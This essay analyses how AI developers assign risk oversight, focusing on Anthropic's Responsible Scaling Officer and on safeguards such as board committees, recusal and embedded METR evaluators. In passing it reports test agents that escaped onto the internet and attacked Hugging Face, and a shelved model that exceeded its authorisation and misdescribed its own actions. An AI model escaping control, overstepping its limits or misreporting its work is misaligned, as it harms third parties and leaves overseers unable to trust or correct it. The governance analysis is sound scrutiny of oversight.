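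A founder can also choose how strict a safety limit to set. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, but Anthropic waits two weeks. UNN attributes the shorter wait to the pressure AI companies face from investors and competitors. Two weeks may still be long enough to catch some problems, but the difference shows how someone who sets a safety limit and also depends on the business can adopt a weaker limit than the one they sincerely believe in.

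The RSO's role will be easier to judge when the delay ends, because someone will have to decide whether Anthropic has made enough progress to begin training. Under version 3.4, the RSO's duties include approving development decisions that rest on the company's risk assessments. If Kaplan is still both RSO and chief science officer, he will help decide whether the safety work is good enough to start training his own next model. Linda Ham was in a similar position when her view of the foam strike affected her own next launch, although she had nothing like his financial stake.

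### Shares and votes

Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion during its first day of trading on 19 November and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News. UNN reported that the founders received nearly $2 billion in the offering. A founder who kept 1% of the company, for example, would then have held about $13 billion of shares. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, he would lose $130 million on paper. If a launch went badly enough to halve the price, he would lose $6.5 billion, so his shares also give him a strong reason to avoid a disaster that the market would blame on Anthropic. They give him no such reason to avoid harm that falls mainly on other people or that nobody can trace to the company.

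A founder with a large fortune has a motive to launch, but he can remove the directors who might stop him only if he also has many votes. The relevant figure in the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission is the founders' combined share of the votes after the offering, because they could vote together. As long as the Trust can elect most of the directors, a majority of the ordinary votes would not give the founders the whole board, but it could give them the remaining seats and a say in any change to the company's charter that needs shareholders' approval.

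Wide public ownership also puts new pressure on the RSO. An RSO who refused a launch before the offering had to face his colleagues and some private investors, but a refusal now may also move the share price within minutes. A founder with a secure position can ignore the share price more easily than a hired officer can, but he also loses more money if it falls.

### The European code

Under the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic signed, a chief science officer can be responsible for managing systemic risk but shouldn't also be the executive who monitors it.

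Anthropic could keep a founder as RSO and give the monitoring job to another executive. It describes the RSP as voluntary and puts legal duties that go beyond it into separate compliance documents, so it could name that executive in the framework it uses to comply with European law. Anyone checking would have to look in that framework, because the RSP doesn't mention such a person.

A separate monitor would restore some independent challenge, but the RSP gives her no part in approving a Risk Report. She could join the employees who criticise a draft, and the board would receive her criticism with theirs. The CEO and the RSO would still decide whether to approve the report, unless Anthropic amended the RSP to also require her signature.

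## How do other AI developers assign risk oversight?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not publicly described a role closely equivalent to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. At these companies, staff teams or committees usually assess a model's risks, and senior managers decide whether to release it. This can make a combined role harder to spot, because the conflict of interest may lie with a committee member whose other job outsiders don't know about, or with the chief executive.

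### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a deeper study. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews the planned safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

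OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates. The chief executive is Sam Altman, a co-founder. He is dual-hatted in a way that most chief executives are not, because he rules on the risk himself and is also responsible for the company's revenue. Campos and colleagues might not object to that, since they want a senior manager to own each risk, but they would ask who challenges him.

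The advisory group is the obvious candidate because it has the expertise, but its members work for Altman. Under the framework, the group must also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the danger. The group therefore makes allowances for disruption to the business before Altman does the same. For example, if the group wants to delay a model by ten weeks for extra work but asks for six to limit the disruption, Altman might agree to only three.

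Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the details are very sensitive, so an engineer could notice if Altman launched a model against the group's advice. But outsiders can't judge how independent the group is, because OpenAI did not name its members when it published the framework. Some of them may build the models they assess. Sandhini Agarwal led the group at the time. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

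Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The announcement requirement is the most useful because anyone can check whether OpenAI has met it, while Altman or his staff would judge whether it has met the others.

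In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California's SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice. The summary doesn't identify the separate monitoring executive that the code expects. It mentions a chief compliance officer, a general counsel and a chief information security officer, any of whom might fill that role, but only as people who can propose changes to the document. The full version may be clearer. For details of who decides what, the summary refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*.

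### Safety teams under a research executive

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to a research executive, Mia Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

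Chen's memo, which WIRED saw, linked the change to OpenAI's much faster pace of model training and shorter release cycles, which put more demands on safety staff. If a company finishes a model every few weeks, safety staff who sit outside research may hear of a problem too late to fix it easily. The same argument about early information favours giving oversight to a founder.

The drawback is that Jain's objections now go first to someone responsible for research as well as safety. Glaese had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, so her research is closer to safety than most. It isn't clear how much responsibility she has for making models more powerful. If she has little, her conflict of interest is mild, but if she has a lot, OpenAI has a combined role one level above its head of safety, and Jain would need another route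 to the board when the two disagreed.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead its preparedness work. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but a spokesperson denied this in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

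Under the new arrangement, the people assessing each danger work more closely with those building the models. The Next Web points out that a central risk team's warnings can be filed and not acted on, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for that reason. But someone still has to consider the risks together, a job that now seems to belong to Jain. A model that falls just short of the danger thresholds for both hacking and self-improvement might be more worrying than either specialist would conclude alone.

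The reorganisation probably doesn't explain OpenAI's worst safety failure of the summer. In July, agents it was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the attack was foreseeable. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack came that weekend. The staff changes became public on 10 July, after OpenAI had decided to resume the tests.

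Those decisions resemble the ones about Columbia's foam more than a launch decision, because each was about whether to interrupt work already under way. OpenAI's framework gives little guidance on who should decide that, apart from leaving the advisory group some discretion over when to study a model more deeply. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, and that its new monitoring of models adds about 20% to the computing power they need. Glaese may be able to get that computing power more easily than an outsider could, but that will leave less for research.

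### The committee that Altman left

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with CEO Sam Altman as a member. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight, also joined. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety practices within 90 days, so several of its members were reviewing practices they were partly responsible for.

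That September, after the review, the committee recommended that it become independent. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all outside directors. The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a launch until the company dealt with its safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge. A year later, Fortune (2025) described the committee as able to halt a release it found unsafe.

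This is the clearest case among AI developers of a company removing an executive from a body that oversees him. It took almost no reorganisation, which suggests that a company can sometimes separate a combined role in four months if the role is on a board committee. Separating one in the research department may take longer, because the company has to find somebody else who understands the work.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which still oversees safety at the company after the restructuring of October 2025. When the company's directors make safety decisions, they may consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. In the launch example, they should apply society's limit of 10% rather than the company's 33%. Nobody can observe which limit directors have in mind, but the rule at least gives a director who objects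 a legal reason to do so.

Kolter testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused delays many other times by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is better evidence of real authority than anything in the framework. It would be more informative to know how many launches the committee reviewed and whether OpenAI would have delayed those models anyway.

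The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority, but whoever prepares its briefings will have most of the real authority. The committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face attack isn't public.

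Members who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company review the company's safety after helping to approve its commercial plans. At the time of the critics' report, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring.

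Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, seems to fill that place. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. This lets him hear the company's plans without being responsible for its profits. He also gives the committee a second technical expert, which should make weak tests harder to hide in a briefing.

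### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes described its own actions inaccurately in tests.

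The Greek news site Reporter.gr, summarising the same interview, reports that the model did worse on these points than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe, but it was better at finishing long tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily at obstacles.

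The press accounts don't name the person at the company who made the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, Altman or someone he designated would have made it after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Jain's explanation suggests that her teams' tests were the main evidence. The board's committee could also have demanded a delay. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that the committee oversees such decisions and that staff "may" review them with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group considered this model.

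What the case shows about the arrangement depends on who decided to stop the launch. If Jain recommended against it and Glaese and Altman agreed, a safety team under a research executive stopped a product that was weeks from release, and that is evidence the arrangement can work. If the committee insisted, the outside directors deserve the credit. If Altman acted first, the case resembles Amodei's pause at Anthropic, which a chief executive could order without holding a safety post.

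Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. The company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did will annoy paying customers, so even an executive who thought only of profit might have shelved it. In the earlier launch example, if the company bore 900 of the 1,000 in damage instead of 300, because most of the harm fell on its own customers and reputation, its limit would drop from 33% to about 11%, close to society's 10%.

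A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers people who don't use it. Jain said OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, though it also wants development inside the company to be safe. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so some of the danger arises before any release decision.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind divides risk oversight between councils, and senior executives have led both of the main ones. In April 2025 it described an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) The council studies the risks of such systems and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's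 AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired this second council with Helen King, a senior director for responsibility.

The 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework required it to write a response plan when a model neared a danger threshold. An "appropriate" governance body had to approve the plan, which could be either of these councils or a compliance council at Google, the parent company. A model that had reached a threshold could go on general release only after such a body judged the safety case adequate.

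Legg is the closest counterpart to Anthropic's founders, though his conflict of interest is probably milder than Jared Kaplan's at Anthropic. He has a founder's standing, but his post is scientific, other executives run the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and his council mostly makes recommendations. Ibrahim holds one of the posts that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision names in its ban on dual-hatting. King had no product to deliver, so King and Ibrahim together were better placed than Ibrahim alone to notice a problem that delayed a project.

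Splitting the decision between several bodies also has drawbacks. Schuett warned against dividing responsibility for a risk between several executives, and a framework that lets any of three councils approve a plan makes it hard to know whom to blame. It could also let a project team choose the council most likely to agree. The Google-wide council gives DeepMind researchers another place to take objections, but Google uses Gemini in its own search engine and phones, so it has a stake in the decision.

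### Meta and xAI

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, assigned the first review to the research and product teams involved, joined by other specialists as needed. An unnamed leadership team then asked for more tests, required more safeguards or approved the model. It is normal for the people who know a model best to act as the first line of defense, but the framework described no separate officer whose job was to disagree with them.

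Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, co-founded the company, chairs its board and controls most of the shareholders' votes. An objection to a launch can't go much higher than him, because directors who overruled him could lose their seats. If he takes part in the decision, people at Meta have less standing to object than people at the other three companies.

xAI's 2025 framework provided for risk owners, each responsible for an area such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. That is half of what Campos and colleagues recommend, but the framework had no separate executive to challenge the owners. Elon Musk founded and runs xAI, so a risk owner who wanted to stop a launch might have to persuade him.

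### What the scoring study counted

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They supported each score with quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. The governance criteria include decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency.

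Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each governance criterion would score 75%. This "peer ceiling" can be much higher than any company's actual score. For example, if one company scored 75% for its risk officer and 0% for audit, and another scored 0% and 50%, their averages would be 37.5% and 25%, but the ceiling would be 62.5%. The gap between the median and the ceiling was wider on governance than on any other dimension, which suggests that companies could improve there by adopting practices their competitors already use.

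The most relevant criterion was whether the framework provided for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, so at least three scored zero on both criteria.

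Anthropic's 75% should be read with care, because the first two people to hold its post also held senior technical jobs. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. OpenAI's zero leaves out its board committee, which has twice formally asked for a delay. Cohere had the lowest overall score but beat OpenAI on this criterion by mentioning a related role, though few people would conclude that Cohere has the stronger check on its managers.

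The study also measures companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both. A company that follows a different but sensible model, such as Naval Reactors' technical authority, might score badly. But the study's criticism of vague wording applies whichever model a company follows. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Vague wording does the most harm under a combined role, because the person who interprets it also wants to launch.

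### The three tests at each company

The table shows how each company does on the three tests for a combined role. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on what those companies published in 2025.

| Company | Who judges or approves the risk | Are they also responsible for output? | Who else has the standing to object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group assesses it, and the chief executive or his delegate decides | The chief executive is. The group's members are undisclosed | The Foundation's safety committee, which can stop a release |
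| Google DeepMind | Either of two councils or a Google-wide one | Ibrahim is, for operations. Legg holds a scientific post. King is not | Another council or Google itself, but it is unclear which has the last word |
| Meta | Research and product teams review it, and a leadership team decides | The first reviewers are. The leadership team's members are undisclosed | Undisclosed, and the founder controls most shareholder votes |
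| xAI | A risk owner for each area. The final decider is undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

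## Which safeguards can make up for a combined role?

A company that keeps a combined role can still restore some of the lost scrutiny. It can give the officer a full-time deputy, keep her out of decisions on her own projects, require a second signature, let staff report problems to someone else, set up a board committee, bring in outside reviewers or set a date for splitting the posts. However, her incentive to approve a launch, her review of her own work and the lack of a second reviewer are separate problems, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

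To prevent a bad launch, someone must spot the problem and someone must have the power to act on it. Deputies and outside experts are usually better at spotting problems, while directors have more power to act, so these safeguards depend heavily on whether the two groups talk to each other.

### A launch that depends on a filter

Suppose a co-founder leads research at an AI company and also decides whether its models are safe to release. As in the earlier launch example, her new model would earn the company $100 million in its first year. An accident would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $300 million. The company's policy limits the chance of an accident to 10%.

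Without protection, the chance would be 40%. The company has a filter that refuses dangerous requests, and the chance falls in proportion to the share of attempts it stops. The filter stopped 80% of attempts in a test with amateur attackers, which puts the chance at 8%, but only half in a test with skilled attackers, which puts it at 20%. A stronger filter would cut the chance to 2%, but the delay would cost the company $60 million in sales.

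The co-founder thinks the first test is more realistic, so she approves the launch. If the second test is the better guide, the company can still expect to gain $40 million (100 − 0.2 × 300), but society, including the company, can expect to lose $100 million (100 − 0.2 × 1,000). If the company waited for the stronger filter, it could expect to gain $34 million and society $20 million. Launching now is therefore slightly better for the company but much worse for everyone else.

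### A deputy who runs the process

With a full-time deputy, someone other than the co-founder would again review the safety case, notice the second test, and ask why the case relies on the first. But the co-founder can reply that skilled attackers are rare and launch anyway, and she probably has a say in the deputy's pay.

The deputy would be more useful if she could send her objections straight to the directors, and if the co-founder needed their consent to dismiss her. Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling in 2024, but its current policy doesn't mention the post and so gives it neither protection. The board does receive the internal criticism of each Risk Report, so a deputy's written objection would reach the directors, but only after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had approved the report.

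### Stepping aside from one's own projects

Recusal means an officer takes no part in a particular decision. It prevents officers from reviewing their own work, and it removes the incentive problem if the substitute has nothing to gain from the launch. It works best when few decisions involve the officer's own work. A bank's credit chief who also runs risk could step aside from the few loans he arranged himself.

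At an AI company whose main models come from one research organisation, the officer might have to step aside from almost every decision about them. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) described Jared Kaplan as guiding Anthropic's long-term research agenda and overseeing development of its foundational models with other senior technical leaders. If an RSO in that position recused himself from his own projects, he would have few models left to rule on, and it would be simpler to give the post to someone else.

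Anthropic's policy has no recusal rule. If the RSO stepped aside and nobody replaced him, the CEO would decide alone. The choice of substitute matters too. In the filter example, a head of product would probably want the launch even more than the co-founder does, while a head of security might insist on the test with skilled attackers. A company should name the substitute in advance, because an officer who chooses her own stand-in may choose someone who agrees with her.

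### A second signature

If two people must sign, either can stop the launch. A second signature is therefore the strongest safeguard available inside management, if the second signer reads the evidence and is willing to refuse. A chief executive who received a summary that put the risk at 8% would probably sign, since he is also responsible for revenue and has no obvious reason to look for a second test.

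Anthropic's two signers, the CEO and the RSO, are both founders, and the overlap in their judgments limits what the second signature adds. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, which it thought would be a relatively small burden. The current policy requires board approval only when the argument about competitors plays a major part.

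Anthropic has also tried using its own model, Claude, as a second reader. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Claude can read hundreds of pages closely, and might well point out the missing test. But it is a strange choice to judge this danger, since it could be misaligned itself. It may also share blind spots with the people who trained it, and it can't refuse to sign.

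### A way around the officer

A reporting channel lets staff take evidence against a decision to someone other than the person who made it. In the example, the engineer who ran the test with skilled attackers could tell a director that the safety case did not account for the test. Anthropic's reporting procedure lets her do this if her complaint is about the RSO's own conduct.

The channel doesn't change the co-founder's incentives, and it may be too slow. The company would investigate, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require a launch to wait for the result. The engineer would also have to show that relying on the easier test broke the policy, and the RSO's duties include judging how the policy applies. A company could hold a launch for a week or two while a director looked into a complaint about it. Someone could abuse such a rule, but a short, fixed delay would limit the damage.

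Staff also need to see enough to know that something is wrong. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the others with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that some information is sensitive and needs tighter control, especially as the company grows. That is reasonable, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, puts the company's headcount at about 5,300, so the minimum of 200 is less than 4% of employees. An engineer outside that group might not be able to tell whether her test was missing from the full report or only from her copy.

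Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An engineer who raised a concern internally without result could therefore resign and speak out, although she would still have to protect confidential information.

### Directors and trustees

Unlike a deputy, a board committee can get a launch stopped. It also reduces the self-review problem because its members have no research of their own to defend, although directors who own shares still gain when a launch succeeds. But like OpenAI's committee, it depends on what managers tell it. If the co-founder's paper gives the risk as 8%, the committee has no reason to object.

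The committee stops many more problems when someone who knows the work can speak to its members directly. Suppose a deputy notices 90% of problems like the filter but persuades the co-founder to act on only 30% of those, so she stops 27% of all such problems. The committee notices only 20% but gets its way on 90% of those, so it stops 18%. If they work separately and their chances of stopping a problem are independent, together they stop about 40%. If the deputy can take every problem she notices to the committee, they stop at least 81%.

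Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported from the company's share-sale filing that the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to test its products before selling them, but running Novartis leaves him limited time to read test results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no part in approving a release. The committee could ask the full board to intervene, though usually only after the decision. OpenAI's committee has a clearer role because it can delay a release.

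The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to ignore profit. Its five trustees vote a single share that pays them nothing and that they can't sell, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Since version 3.2 of the RSP, in April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A trustee who heard about the filter at a regular Trust briefing could ask for an expert opinion without the co-founder's permission.

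But the Trust can't block an ordinary release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei either. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him, and that would take far longer than a launch decision.

The Trust also has less control of the board than it appears to. It elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and Head Topics reports that the founders are expected to control that committee. Its members include the CEO's sister, Daniela Amodei. If the founders do control it, the deciding vote in a three-to-three split over a launch would belong to a director they had accepted. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the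 employees support them, and he describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### Outside reviewers

An outsider who studies the evidence restores the second look, with fewer of the company's assumptions. If she can publish her findings, she can also change the company's incentives. In the filter example, the company gains only $6 million more by launching now than by waiting. If her published criticism would cost it more than that in lost customers, it would do better to wait, even though she couldn't stop the launch.

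Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The check doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". It could catch a late test like the one in Anthropic's first year, but the filter decision would pass because staff wrote a report, colleagues commented on it and the required people signed.

Reviewers of a Risk Report comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning, its estimate of the risk and whether its redactions were justified. They see nearly everything, since Anthropic may withhold only what the law or its legal rights require. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may arrive more than five weeks after the two executives have made their decision.

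Comments that arrive after a launch can still be useful. If the 20% chance of an accident were spread evenly over the year, those five weeks would account for only about two percentage points, so a company that fixed its filter then would avoid most of the danger. A late review is much less useful if a thief has already copied the model. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

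Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Trust asks for one or if a report on a "highly capable" model is significantly redacted. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model is highly capable.

Outsiders already disagree about that. Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluator METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. If that part is the threshold for AI research, outside review is now required for any Risk Report with significant redactions.

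Anthropic had already invited some reviews of its Risk Reports. METR had examined several over the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one METR review questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. That finding is useful because a weak argument may reach the right answer for one model and the wrong one for the next. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a pilot review of an earlier report and then began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

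In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, as a rule, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the designs could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

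An embedded evaluator could come across the test with skilled attackers without anyone sending it to her. This is her main advantage over a reviewer who reads only a finished report. She could also ask the engineer about it informally. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

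SecureBio has less freedom, because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. None of the three levels lets evaluators stop a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 25 days after announcing the METR arrangement, and METR could have criticised the launch but not blocked it.

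The table sets out Anthropic's main safeguards, apart from the CEO's signature and the reporting channel.

| Safeguard | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Has Anthropic used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Responsible Scaling | Anthropic | Probably most test results | No | Anthropic advertised the job in 2024 |
| Yearly compliance check | Anthropic | Whether staff followed procedures | No | Unclear |
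| Board safety and risk committee | The board | Mainly what managers send the board | Only through the full board | It has members, but its decisions are unclear |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The report, almost complete | No | METR and SecureBio have reviewed reports, at least partly before the Trust's approval became necessary |
| Embedded METR evaluators | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Roughly what internal risk staff see | No, but they can publish | Since October 2026 |

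### When colleagues choose the safeguard

Most of these people owe their position to the executives they are supposed to check, or to a board those executives influence. Critics can reasonably argue that founders will pick agreeable reviewers, and that reviewers who want to be invited back will become more agreeable. The auditors whom Moore and colleagues studied leaned slightly towards whoever they imagined had hired them. CNA reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the evaluators. Reuters found earlier that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

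Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs described another in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people reading everything an AI company's staff produce would spend most of their time keeping up, though he still preferred six to none. Gontarek and Belghitar found that close supervision may make up for combining the roles of chief executive and chair, but these differences make their finding only weak support for Anthropic's version.

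The best reply to the critics is METR's November study, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff, and was separate from the embedded team's work. It attributed most of the increase to AI itself and found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, which was awkward for a company whose CEO was calling for a slower pace. METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

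But Anthropic decided how much of the study the public could read. METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was the first RSO, now leads much of the company's safety work. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too. He may be right, but readers have to trust either him or METR, which has no shares in the company.

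Who chose a reviewer seems to matter less if she can publish her evidence, because people who distrust her can check it. The choice matters much more for a second signer or a board committee, whose main job is to refuse when necessary. When a committee doesn't object, outsiders can't easily tell whether it saw no reason to or didn't want to.

A company could make its choices harder to undo. For example, the Trust might pick the embedded evaluators and give them a fixed term that Anthropic could end early only with the Trust's consent, much as two secretaries must agree to remove the head of Naval Reactors. The RSP is currently voluntary. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that Anthropic can change its contents at any time, so the whole arrangement depends on trust in Anthropic. The board must approve each change, which is some protection, but the founders have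 a large say in who sits on the board.

A law could take the choice away from the company. In November, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, as well as embedded evaluators, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Regulators could block a release, or even training inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In the filter example, a regulator with that power could require the stronger filter whatever the co-founder thought of the two tests. The voluntary White House accord is much weaker. Even with licensing, companies might still be able to choose the most lenient testers.

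### A date for splitting the roles

A young company that can't yet find or afford a qualified second person can set a date or event for splitting the roles, such as its 500th employee, its first model above a danger threshold, or its initial public offering. This wouldn't stop the launch in the filter example, but if the co-founder knew that a successor would read her files within a year, she would have a reason to record why she preferred one test to the other.

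Anthropic's policy contains no such date, and the company has gone public without promising to separate the jobs. It could afford to separate them. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the year to September 2026 as $35 billion. An independent risk office of 50 people at $1 million each would cost about 0.14% of that, roughly the same share as the risk team cost the large bank in the earlier example.

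Finding the right person would be harder than paying for one. Few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge a chief science officer, and most of them work for him or for a competitor. The company could therefore split the job in stages. It could appoint a separate executive to monitor risk now, which would also fit the European code. Once she knew the work, she could take over the power to approve or refuse launches, and the founder would stay on as an adviser.

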